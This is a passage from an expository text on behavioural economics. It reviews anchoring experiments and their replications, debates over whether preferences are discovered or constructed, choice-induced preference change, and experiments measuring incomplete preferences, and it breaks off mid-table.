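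The instability also appeared when no money was involved. Ariely and colleagues had 59 people choose between the sound and a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Gatorade, a sports drink. People who had first considered one minute of the sound would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds. Even though they had sampled both the sound and the drink, they had no fixed rate for trading one for the other.

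### Good or bad?

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) tested whether people sometimes lack even a settled sense of whether an experience is good or bad. Its title refers to the Mark Twain character who gets his friends to pay for a turn at whitewashing a fence by treating the chore as a privilege. The researchers told 146 students that Ariely, their professor, would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3 per cent said yes. They asked the others whether they would attend if they were paid $2, and 59 per cent said yes. Everyone then learned that the reading would be free. Of the students asked about paying, 35 per cent wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about being paid.

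In another class, some students first considered paying $10 to hear ten minutes of poetry, while others considered receiving $10 to listen. Both groups then priced readings of one, three and six minutes. On average, the first group offered to pay and the second asked to be paid. Both named larger sums for longer readings, so each group's answers were orderly, but the groups disagreed about whether listeners should pay or be paid.

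A third class of 81 students heard a one-minute sample before answering. Both versions of the question were on the same sheet, and the last digit of each student's social security number determined which one to answer, so everyone could see that the assignment was arbitrary. Even so, 49 per cent of those who had considered paying were willing to attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those who had considered receiving money. Among students who answered the same question, the size of the digit made no difference.

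This is strong evidence that people's answers depend on the question, but weaker evidence that they had no idea whether they would enjoy the reading. On average, both groups in the third class valued the reading at less than nothing and wanted compensation, $1.13 in one group and $4.46 in the other. The question may also have changed what "free" seemed to mean. A free event looks like a bargain to someone who has just thought about paying, and like unpaid work to someone who has just thought about receiving money. A student could feel this even if they knew how much they liked Whitman.

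### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment in a laboratory for *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012). WTP, or willingness to pay, is the most a buyer would give, and WTA, or willingness to accept, is the least a seller would take. They replaced social security digits with computer-generated numbers and changed some of the goods. They found very weak effects for goods and none for simple lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100. When people sold goods, the correlations between the random number and the stated price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21.

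Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why earlier results conflicted. In their first experiment, they varied whether people got their number from social security digits or by drawing a card from a deck of 100, and whether they took part in a class or a laboratory. In the next, they presented the exercise as either a class activity or an experiment. They found a clear overall anchoring effect in both experiments, but none of these details explained the earlier conflict. In the first experiment, the average bid rose by 19 cents for each extra dollar in the random number.

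A larger test in Amsterdam found that a random price had almost no effect on how much people asked for a bottle of wine. Each of 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90 and decided whether to sell the bottle for that amount. They then named the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled above-median prices asked for €6.07 on average, and the rest asked for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was large enough that it should have revealed even a moderate effect.

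The table compares the average valuations of people with numbers in the top fifth with those of people in the bottom fifth. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Each range covers the different goods or lotteries in an experiment.

| Experiment | People | Source of the number | Top fifth divided by bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | 55 | Social security digits | 2.2 to 3.5 |
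| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | 79 | Computer | 1.1 to 1.4 for five goods, about 3 for the sixth |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | 78 | Computer | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling lotteries | 108 | Computer | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment, buying | 116 | Digits or cards | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second experiment, buying | 82 | Cards | 1.3 to 2.2 |
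| Amsterdam, selling wine | 316 | Ten-sided die | 1.07 |

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and used it to argue for caution about striking first results. The share of positive findings that are false depends on the significance level, how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with, and how likely the experiments were to detect a real effect. Suppose 10 of every 100 hypotheses are true, and 5 per cent of tests of false hypotheses give a positive result by chance. Experiments that detect 80 per cent of real effects then yield 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, while experiments that detect only 20 per cent yield 2 true findings and the same 4.5 false ones.

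In their replication, people who had considered 50 cents asked for about 29 per cent more than those who had considered 10. That was roughly half the original effect and not statistically significant. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that this was not a failure to replicate. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original, but the margin of error extended up to 0.64. Nearly half of the valuations were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. They also argued that the original p-values were too small for selective reporting to be a likely explanation. Their argument that the replication did not fail is convincing, because the result was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. But their reply doesn't restore the original estimate, because 0.94 lies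 well outside the margin of error.

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies from 24 articles. The average correlation between the anchor and the valuation was 0.27 or 0.29, depending on the statistical model, so the anchor accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in what people would pay or accept. Results differed widely between studies, and newer ones tended to find smaller effects. Using real payments made no clear difference to the size of the effect. The average correlation was 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the good, such as the price another person had paid, and 0.21 for explicitly random ones.

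A correlation of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam result, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as random. Li and colleagues class social security digits as random, but Fudenberg and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a third of participants thought their digits were informative. Few experiments other than those by Fudenberg and his co-authors and the Amsterdam team made the randomness completely clear to participants. Across the experiments that did, the average effect is close to zero. The Amsterdam team therefore concluded that people mistake meaningless numbers for information. Anchoring also appeared with the card draws, which is some evidence against this view, but the instructions never ruled out a link between the cards and the goods' real prices.

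The evidence is even weaker for numbers that people merely come across, such as the 97 in the restaurant name Studio 97. According to Replication Index, a blog that assesses published research, 73 per cent of published tests of these "incidental" anchors found an effect. From the distribution of the results, it estimated that only about 6 per cent of all such tests would find one, barely more than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

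### Are the effects larger for unfamiliar goods?

If people construct values mainly for unfamiliar goods, anchors should influence their valuations of those goods more than their valuations of familiar ones. The Amsterdam team compared incentivised experiments and found this pattern, but only where the anchor was informative or people might have thought it was. When the anchor was clearly random, the team found no effect for either kind of good.

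That comparison depends on how one classifies the goods. Fudenberg and colleagues thought anchoring had disappeared for their lotteries because people are familiar with risky choices about money. The Amsterdam team classified the same lotteries as unfamiliar, and they were the only unfamiliar option it had with a clearly random anchor. A lottery's complexity may matter more than its familiarity. Fudenberg and colleagues contrast their lotteries with a hypothetical one from an earlier experiment, which offered a 17 per cent chance of $287 and an 83 per cent chance of $18.50. The correlation between the anchor and the price for that lottery was 0.45.

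Other results suggest that familiarity offers limited protection against anchoring. A 2017 article by Jozef Bavolár and others, one of those that Li and colleagues pooled, reported that experience with a product did not affect anchoring. In a third experiment, Yoon and colleagues told some participants to recall what they had paid for similar items, and still found an anchoring effect. But each item had its own deck, with prices based on what earlier participants would pay, so a buyer who drew a price from the vacuum-cleaner deck might reasonably have taken it as a clue to the vacuum cleaner's value.

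Ana could sensibly raise her bid for durian after seeing a high price. She doesn't know how it tastes or what it usually costs, and a high price suggests that other people think it is worth having, so she may have learned something. The higher bid would still mean she had no firm value before, but it wouldn't make her new value arbitrary.

### A gap or a rough estimate?

Ariely and colleagues propose that people have a range of acceptable prices. This looks much like the range that Karni and Vierø use to measure a preferential gap. For example, Ana may be undecided about a durian at any price from £2 to £6.

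But she might instead have a single value that she can only estimate roughly, as in the models of noisy valuation that some economists prefer. Suppose a buyer's own estimate for a keyboard is $20, and she gives the anchor a weight of 0.2:

bid = 0.2 × anchor + 0.8 × $20.

Suppose a buyer has a single estimate of what an unfamiliar item is worth, but anchors shift her bids. She bids $18 after an anchor of $10 and $32 after an anchor of $80. A second buyer has no single estimate and finds any price between $18 and $32 plausible. According to an old account of anchoring, people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible figure. The second buyer would therefore move up from $10 to $18 and down from $80 to $32, making the same bids as the first.

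More extreme anchors could help distinguish a fixed weight from a range with limits. After an anchor of $200, the formula gives a bid of $56, while the buyer with a gap still bids no more than $32. Yoon and colleagues found that the strength of anchoring depends on how much of the range of people's valuations lies between the low and high anchors, and they cite an experiment in which extreme anchors had no significant effect. This fits a range with limits better than a fixed weight. However, someone making an estimate would also be right to ignore an absurd figure, and the range might consist of values she thinks could be her true one rather than prices she can't rank.

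In the Amsterdam experiment, participants priced their wine, traded in small markets where they could see each other's offers, and then priced it again. The average distance of their valuations from the group's mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64. This convergence could mean that participants were revising rough estimates, since other traders' offers are evidence of what the wine is worth, or that they were using those offers to pick a price within a gap in their preferences.

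The original method could hardly have detected a gap, because it required an exact price. Each time someone in the first sound experiment named a figure, the computer asked whether they would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more. It prompted them to reconsider unless they said no to the lower amount and yes to the higher one. A person who was undecided at every amount from 30 to 60 cents had to choose one figure and treat it as the exact point where her preference switched.

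## How do preferences form through experience?

Suppose Ana tastes durian for the first time and loves it. She may already have had a palate suited to durian, and tasting it made her aware of this. Or the occasion may have helped create her liking, since she picked the fruit herself and ate it with friends. Either way, her ranking now has fewer gaps. If she discovered her liking, any route that included a fair taste of durian would have led her to the same ranking. If the occasion helped create it, a different first encounter could have left her preferring salak.

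### The discovered preference hypothesis

The economist Charles Plott defended the first account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), calling it the "discovered preference hypothesis". As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but their choices don't necessarily reveal them. Biases can influence people who face an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. Plott could therefore accept that first answers are erratic, as in the anchoring experiments, and still hold that standard theory describes the choices people eventually make.

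The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that this treats people as rational underneath whenever they behave irrationally. He compared it to a science of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance. The same cue helps them when they judge distances correctly. By the same reasoning, the process that produces someone's unstable first valuation may also produce the stable one that follows, in which case a theory would have to explain the stability as well as the instability.

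Evidence from repeated markets partly supports the hypothesis. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) studied two well-known anomalies. One is that people tend to demand more for giving up a good than they would pay to get it, and the other is preference reversal, where someone chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. With repeated trading, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but the reversals did not fade in the same way. Sugden adds that when he and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis, violations of expected utility theory often persisted despite repeated experience with real incentives.

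Even the shrinking price difference may not come from people discovering their tastes. A seller who knows that a mug is worth £6 to her may ask for £10 out of a habit of haggling, and then learn in an auction that this loses her sales. The economists Braga and Starmer call this "institutional learning" and distinguish it from "value learning", which is learning about one's own tastes. Ana could find out whether she likes durian only through value learning.

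### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment that seemed to show that people create preferences by choosing. Participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable about having given up the rejected item's good points and accepted the chosen item's bad ones, and they supposedly relieve this discomfort by changing how much they like each item. If that is right, an arbitrary choice between two options could create a preference where the person had been indifferent or had no ranking at all.

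Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's liking changes. Suppose Ana's true liking is 7.4 out of 10 for mango and 6.6 for papaya. Ratings are imprecise, and the first time she gives both a 7. When she has to choose, she will probably take the mango. Her second ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6, so the chosen fruit seems to have gained 0.4 and the rejected one to have lost 0.4, although her tastes have stayed the same. This happens because the experimenter sorts the fruits by her choice, which already depended on the difference her first ratings missed.

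Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people rate everything twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which cannot have caused the movement. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical proof behind the objection is incorrect as stated. But the objection still holds without the proof. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with tastes that never changed, and the pattern still appeared.

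A better design stops people's existing tastes from influencing the choice. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed for two thousandths of a second, but the display contained nonsense strings. Participants then gave higher ratings to the destination they thought they had picked, while ratings didn't change when a computer made the choice. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that properly controlled for existing tastes and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis.

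Other evidence conflicts on whether merely choosing something makes people like it more. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies free of the statistical problem and found support for a real effect. But *Does choice change preferences?*, a large preregistered experiment with real incentives that effectively randomised people's first choices, found no support for one. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* found none either, in an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly. A blind-choice test in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* also found no change, but it had only 44 participants, and a sample of that size would miss an effect of 0.26 more than half the time. If there is an effect, it is probably small.

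People's beliefs about what they chose may matter more. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes an experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and participants in earlier experiments of this kind readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. When people saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time for ordinary pairs and 56 per cent for switched ones, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. Their earlier tastes can't explain the difference, because the experimenters decided which pairs to switch. But some participants may only have wanted to be consistent with the choice they thought they had made.

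People easily forget which smell they chose, so smells can help test whether choices change preferences even when they are not remembered. In two experiments, Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, found that ratings of chosen and rejected smells moved apart and remained so a week later, even when people had forgotten their choices. Both experiments used a variant of Brehm's design, so fixed tastes could also explain the result, as Chen and Risen's objection holds. A third experiment controlled for this objection and again found a lasting effect.

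### When trying something new pays

If tastes exist before experience, people still have to try things to learn them, and that can mean giving up a better option. Suppose an apple is worth 0.4 to Ana at every meal. Durian is worth 0.9 a meal if she likes it and 0.2 if she doesn't, and she thinks the probability that she likes it is 0.1. She will know whether she does after eating one.

The expected value of that first durian is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which is 0.13 less than the value of an apple. If she dislikes it, she goes back to apples and loses nothing more. If she likes it, she gains 0.5 at every later meal. Her expected gain from the tasting is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per later meal. That adds up to 0.10 over two later meals and 0.15 over three, so trying durian is worthwhile only if she has at least four meals left, counting the tasting itself.

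| Meals left | Apples every time | Durian first, then whichever fruit is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.32 |

An agent with three meals left never learns whether she likes durian, and waiting only leaves her with fewer meals. Impatience can also prevent her from learning. Suppose Ana has endless meals ahead but values each one at only a fraction δ of the one before it. The later gains from trying durian are then worth 0.05 × δ/(1 − δ). This exceeds 0.13 only if δ is above about 0.72, so with a lower δ she always eats apples.

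Economists and statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about a machine only by playing it. Someone who always plays the machine that looks best so far may never find a better one, but someone who keeps testing all of them wastes money on the bad ones. Ana's problem is easy because she can learn how much she likes durian by trying it once, whereas a single trial usually gives only rough evidence.

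In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) find that people are less likely to learn their own tastes if they are impatient, risk averse, poor or short-lived. They are also less likely to learn whether they like goods that are rare, expensive, available only in large quantities or less promising than the alternatives. Ana's numbers illustrate some of these effects. She needs three later meals to make tasting durian worthwhile. She needs eleven if durian is on sale at only one later meal in four, or six if apples are worth 0.5 to her. According to the theory, people's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best.

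All this assumes that Ana can put a probability on liking durian. If she knows little about it, she may only be able to say that the chance is between 2 and 20 per cent. At every probability in that range, the apple is better if she has one meal left, and tasting the durian is better if she has twenty or more. From two to nineteen meals, the answer depends on the probability, so she may be unable to rank the plan of tasting durian against the plan of sticking to apples. An agent who can't rank two fruits can therefore still have a clear reason to try one, provided she has long enough to benefit.

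### An experiment with made-up fruit

It is hard to tell whether people have learned their real tastes, because an experimenter has nothing to check them against. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) avoided this problem by assigning tastes to its participants. In an online game, 646 people spent a small budget in each round on bread and ten fictional fruits, and earned money according to the value of what they bought. Bread was always on sale and always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which differed from person to person, and was on sale in either a quarter or half of the rounds.

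Participants began with a guess of each fruit's value, which was the true value plus or minus a random number. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value. Some people played for 10 rounds and others for 20.

By the end of the longer game, people had tried about 87 per cent of the goods on average, although 98.5 per cent had been on sale at some point. Half had tried everything, compared with 16 per cent in the shorter game. Most had stopped looking, since 86 per cent bought nothing new in the last three rounds. Their choices contradicted earlier ones less often as the game went on. Yet in the final round they still earned 4.6 per cent less than they could have if they had known the value of every good. In the shorter game the loss was 9.3 per cent.

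The starting guesses were about right on average, but by round 20 the guesses for fruits people had never tried were about 15 points too low. People buy a fruit when their guess is too high and find out they were wrong, but they leave it alone when their guess is too low, so the mistake remains. Ana's list of foods she is sure she wouldn't like may be too long for the same reason.

As the theory predicts, people were less likely to learn about fruits that were rare, had low guessed values or competed with attractive alternatives. People with smaller budgets and shorter games also learned less. Contrary to the theory, those with 20 rounds ahead tried fewer of the available goods in the first round than those with 10, even though they had more to gain from early experiments. In 21 per cent of choices, participants made the mistake of buying a good they knew was worth less than another on sale,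 though usually by only a few points.

The game shows how much people would fail to learn even if their tastes existed before they tried things. It can't show that real tastes do exist beforehand, because the experimenters fixed every value in advance. Every fruit also came with a number, so participants never faced Ana's original difficulty of having no figure to start from.

### Choosing music

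An experiment in Paris studied people's real tastes in music. In each of 50 rounds, 140 people chose one of four styles, listened to a random one-minute sample of it and rated the sample on a ten-point scale. For 68 of them, the styles were pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues. The other 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which they were unlikely to know well. Unlike one bite of durian, one sample couldn't show listeners whether they liked a style, because they might dislike one piece and love the next.

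The researchers fitted a bandit model to the choices. In the model, a listener has an estimate of how much she likes each style and revises it after each sample:

new estimate = old estimate + ρ × (experience − old estimate).

The weight ρ is larger for styles she knows less well and shrinks as she hears more. If her estimate for a style is 5, a sample strikes her as an 8, and ρ is 0.14, her new estimate is 5.42. The model also allows for listeners growing tired of a style. To choose, the listener adds a random amount to each estimate and takes the style with the highest total. She explores more when these random amounts tend to be larger, and the model lets them shrink over time.

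People explored more when the music was unfamiliar. The estimated exploration rate began 1.8 to 3.8 times as high for unfamiliar styles as for familiar ones, depending on the version of the model, but it also fell faster, halving in about 13 rounds rather than 19. Among people hearing unfamiliar music, those who scored highest on openness to experience explored five times as much as those who scored lowest.

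Overall, listeners choosing between unfamiliar styles passed over the one the model predicted they would enjoy most 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.7 per cent for listeners choosing between familiar styles. Someone picking at random from four styles would pass it over 75 per cent of the time. About half of the people in the unfamiliar group seemed to choose at random throughout.

These departures aren't all mistakes, since a listener may pick a less promising style to learn about it or for a change. But with unfamiliar music, people who explored a lot in the first 12 rounds gave the same average rating over all 50 rounds, 4.87, as those who explored little. With familiar styles, the early explorers gave slightly higher ratings on average, at 5.68 compared with 5.43.

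The model gives every listener a total ordering at every moment, because it assigns each style a number. A listener who can't rank African and European music against each other might also switch between them, and the model would count that as exploration. Ok and Tserenjigmid's test could in principle distinguish this incomplete ordering from exploration by comparing choices across different menus, but it can't here because every round offered the same four styles.

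### Paying to find out

People who value what they learn from trying a new good should sometimes pay more for it than their expected enjoyment alone would justify. If Ana has ten meals left, her first durian is worth 0.27 as food and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 as information. The total of 0.72 is above the 0.4 she gets from an apple, even though she expects to enjoy the apple more.

People pay surprisingly high prices for new foods in laboratory auctions. They may do so because they want to learn whether they like the food, or because taking part in an experiment is itself a novelty. *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* tests both explanations. Participants bid in four consecutive auctions for candy bars, mangos and irradiated meat, which differed in how familiar they were. The desire to learn was the main reason for the high bids, and the novelty of the experiment alone did not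 inflate them. A high first bid for an unfamiliar food is therefore poor evidence that the bidder ranks it above familiar ones, since she may be buying it to find out whether she likes it.

What people learn also depends on how sellers combine goods. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who experiences bundles, such as playlists or sets of recommended products, and has to infer how much each part contributed. Suppose durian is worth 8 to Ana and salak 2, but she believes each is worth 5. A fruit salad with one of each gives her 10, as she expected, so she can eat it every day without discovering her mistake. A salad with two durians and one salak gives her 18 when she expected 15, so she learns that something is better than she thought, but she may attribute some of the improvement to the salak.

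In the model, consumers learn most when they get goods one at a time. A platform that doesn't know their tastes can slow their learning most by bundling goods that are already popular and often appear together. It can speed up learning by offering unusual combinations. These results are theoretical and assume that consumers draw correct statistical inferences from everything they have tried. They imply that people can use a product for a long time and still not know how much they like it.

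### Which gaps does experience close?

Experience is most likely to close a gap when the agent doesn't know what an option is like and can easily try it on its own, as with Ana's gap between durian and apples. Some options can't be tried this way. A person may choose a career or a house only a few times in life, and someone who donates to a distant charity may never see what the money achieved. Other options are easy to try but don't seem worth trying, and these gaps can last a lifetime without anyone noticing. If Ana buys apples every week, her choices look the same whether or not she has ever compared apples with durian.

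Some gaps in people's preferences remain even when they have all the information they need. The patient choosing between longer life and better health is one example. Kahneman gave another in a 2015 email to Sugden. People often give conflicting answers to a question about a disease outbreak, depending on whether it describes the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Kahneman had observed informally that people are dumbfounded when they see the conflict and that neither answer strikes them as closer to what they really want, so he concluded that "completeness fails".

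When experience fills a gap in people's preferences, an experiment could help show whether they discovered the new preference or created it. The experimenter could toss a coin to decide which of two fruits each person tries first, then give everyone the same amount of both. If people are discovering their tastes, the order should not affect their final rankings. If the order still predicts which fruit they prefer, the first encounter helped create the preference. Equal amounts are essential because someone whose first durian was unripe might otherwise never try another, and her ranking would then depend on the coin toss even if she had a settled but undiscovered taste for ripe durian.

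*Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) addresses a similar problem with prices. Suppose a trader values a lottery ticket at £6 but asks for £8, and the market price turns out to be £7. She misses a sale that would have left her £1 better off, so she has reason to ask for less next time. A lower asking price would be closer to both her own value and the market price, so she could be either discovering her value or copying the market. The paper therefore looks at traders whose mistakes cost them nothing. A trader who values the ticket at £3 and asks for £4 still sells it for £7. If she then starts asking for more, she isn't correcting a costly mistake.

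Among the 204 participants, asking prices drifted towards uninformative prices in such cases. When mistakes became costly again, the effect sometimes weakened but did not disappear. Isoni and colleagues still rejected the idea that preferences are completely malleable. They thought their results were compatible with people having underlying preferences that outside influences can shift.

A test that randomises which option people try first would miss preferences created by repeated consumption. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker suggested that listening to music builds up a person's capacity to enjoy it. If eating durian works the same way, everyone who eats enough of it will come to like it, whichever fruit they tried first. Their final rankings would agree, as they would if people were discovering tastes they already had, even though eating the fruit had created the liking.

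## How often do people fail to rank two options?

Ana, who can't rank seven of her ten pairs of fruit, is an invented example, so her case isn't evidence of how often real people fail to rank two options. Such failures are hard to count because people who are forced to choose will pick an option even when they can't rank the two.

Experimenters can let people answer "I don't know", but they have to decide what to pay those who do. If a coin toss decides their payment, anyone who likes leaving things to chance has a reason to give that answer. If they get nothing, people who can't rank the options will pick one anyway. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) asked people to mark the range of sums that they were unsure how to rank against a lottery, and then to name a single sum at which they would switch. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, put the share of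 participants who were unsure at least once at 87 per cent. But as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), only the switching point affected pay, so people had no financial reason to report the range accurately.

### Paying to put off the choice

Someone who ranks two options as tied has no reason to pay for more time to decide, because she would be equally happy with either. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea to test whether people could rank lotteries. They let people postpone a decision at a small cost and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

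Costa-Gomes and colleagues tried the same approach with real goods. They used five similarly priced headsets that were hard to compare because some were basic models from famous brands, while a wireless one came from a little-known brand. Participants saw every possible menu of two to five headsets. One group had to choose each time, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Each person then made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one person in four won the headset they chose. In the second of two such experiments, winners lost 50p if they had deferred at that menu the first time, and £6 if they had chosen a headset and then switched to a different one.

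Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35 per cent of participants used the option to defer. These participants also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Most of them behaved as if they had a partial ordering, choosing when one option on the menu ranked highest and deferring when none did.

A person can also defer without having a gap. She might have a clear ranking today but expect to change her mind, and deferring for 50p was the cheaper plan if she saw more than a one-in-twelve chance that she would otherwise pay £6 to switch. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) makes a similar objection to Danan and Ziegelmeyer, whose reading of delay assumes a link between having gaps and wanting to keep one's options open. With 26 menus and a one-in-four chance of winning, deferring at one menu cost only half a penny on average, so a slight reluctance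 to think would have been enough reason to defer. In the first headset experiment, participants could try the headsets on before their final choice, and some may have deferred for that reason, as Ana might if someone offered her a taste of durian.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Other experimenters look at whether people choose to randomise between options. Under expected utility theory, someone with a total ordering never gains by randomising. If durian has utility 8 for Ana and salak has utility 6, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 7, so she does better by taking the durian. If both have utility 8, the toss does too, and she shouldn't pay a penny for it.

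In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between lotteries and sometimes offered them a coin toss for a small fee. Of the participants, 29 per cent paid for the toss, and only on "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. Participants also answered each question three times. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90 per cent of people changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71 per cent when the repetitions came in a row and people knew about them in advance. Changing tastes can't easily explain switching within a few seconds, and most of those who switched said they had done so deliberately.

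People who chose to randomise typically did so to hedge or diversify, which doesn't require a gap in their preferences. An investor may rank a mixture of two shares above either share alone. Preferring a mixture of two lotteries to both of them violates expected utility theory, but it is compatible with a total ordering. A cautious person who can't rank the two lotteries might also choose the mixture, so we can't tell from randomising alone whether someone's preferences have a gap.

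Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, tested people on a bargaining choice instead of a choice between lotteries. One person proposed how to divide €20 and another accepted or rejected the offer. If the second person rejected it, neither got anything. When an offer is low, the receiver's wish for money conflicts with their wish for fair treatment. Receivers could give a plain yes or no, or accept with a probability of their choice. Of the receivers, 86.5 per cent chose to randomise for two or more of the possible offers. Of those who randomised, 66 per cent would pay to use the random answer instead of their plain one, and they would pay more when the probability was close to a half. Their willingness to pay rules out indifference between accepting and rejecting, since an indifferent receiver would gain nothing by randomising. But a receiver with a total ordering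 might also pay, because they think a 50 per cent chance of rejection is the right punishment for a mean offer.

Cettolin and Riedl designed a test in which participants could be indifferent in at most one decision. Participants chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their colour was drawn. They knew the mixture in Urn A, which changed by five balls between decisions, but not the mixture in Urn B, which stayed the same. They could also leave the choice to a random device. Someone who puts her chance of winning from Urn B at 50 per cent is indifferent only when Urn A also offers 50 per cent. Someone who can say only that her chance is between 40 and 60 per cent can't rank the urns when Urn A offers 45, 50 or 55 per cent.

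About half of the participants left the choice to the randomising device more than once. Hardly anyone did so in a second experiment, which compared urns of known mixture with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, the random option was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", and participants had no separate way to report that they were unable to rank the urns. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, the published version of the study attributes some of the randomising to gaps in participants' rankings and some to a liking for randomising.

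### Letting people skip questions

Nielsen and Rigotti looked for a way to let people skip a question without giving them anything in its place. The payoffs of their gambles depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't, while another paid $2 or $14. For each pair, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences. They then used the estimate to choose one gamble from a new pair for that person, and paid out the chosen gamble. Since the researchers left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, people had a reason to answer when they knew their preference and to skip when a guess might distort the estimate.

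More than 1,300 people took part across all versions of the study, 639 of them in the main one. In the main version, 39 per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once in 50 comparisons. These answers made up about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and about 7 per cent among people who gave at least one. The most any participant gave was 17. The share of comparisons is a better guide to how often people get stuck than the share of people, because more people would answer "don't know" at least once if the list were longer.

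Participants seem to have distinguished gaps from ties. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between gambles with very different payoffs. Their gaps were also mostly consistent with their other answers. If someone can't rank gamble A against gamble B, she shouldn't rank B above a gamble that pays more than A whatever the word turns out to be, or below one that pays less than A whatever the word turns out to be. Between 78 and 87 per cent of the strict preferences covered by this rule followed it. The payment scheme was imperfect, because participants learned little about how the estimate worked and could have misjudged the effect of skipping. But among those who never skipped, 91 per cent said they had always preferred one gamble, and fewer than 1 per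 cent said they distrusted the procedure.

Gaps became much more common when Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. They asked 200 new participants about gambles in which symbols stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20. In one comparison, both gambles paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and an unknown amount if it was, with a different symbol in each. This is close to Ana's position when she knows only the names of two fruits, because nothing that participants knew favoured either gamble. Of the participants, 51 per cent called the gambles tied, 36 per cent didn't know and 13 per cent preferred one. So only about half treated equal ignorance as indifference. When both gambles had the same symbol, 93 per cent called them tied, so missing information didn't produce gaps where it made no difference to the ranking.

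Two further comparisons expressed the payoffs as formulas such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1), and about half of the participants said "don't know" to each. In this version, 76 per cent gave that answer at least once. Some may just have been unwilling to do the arithmetic.

The methods produce very different figures, partly because they gave people different numbers of opportunities to avoid choosing.

| Experiment | Options | Way to avoid choosing | Share who used it | Possible reason other than a gap |
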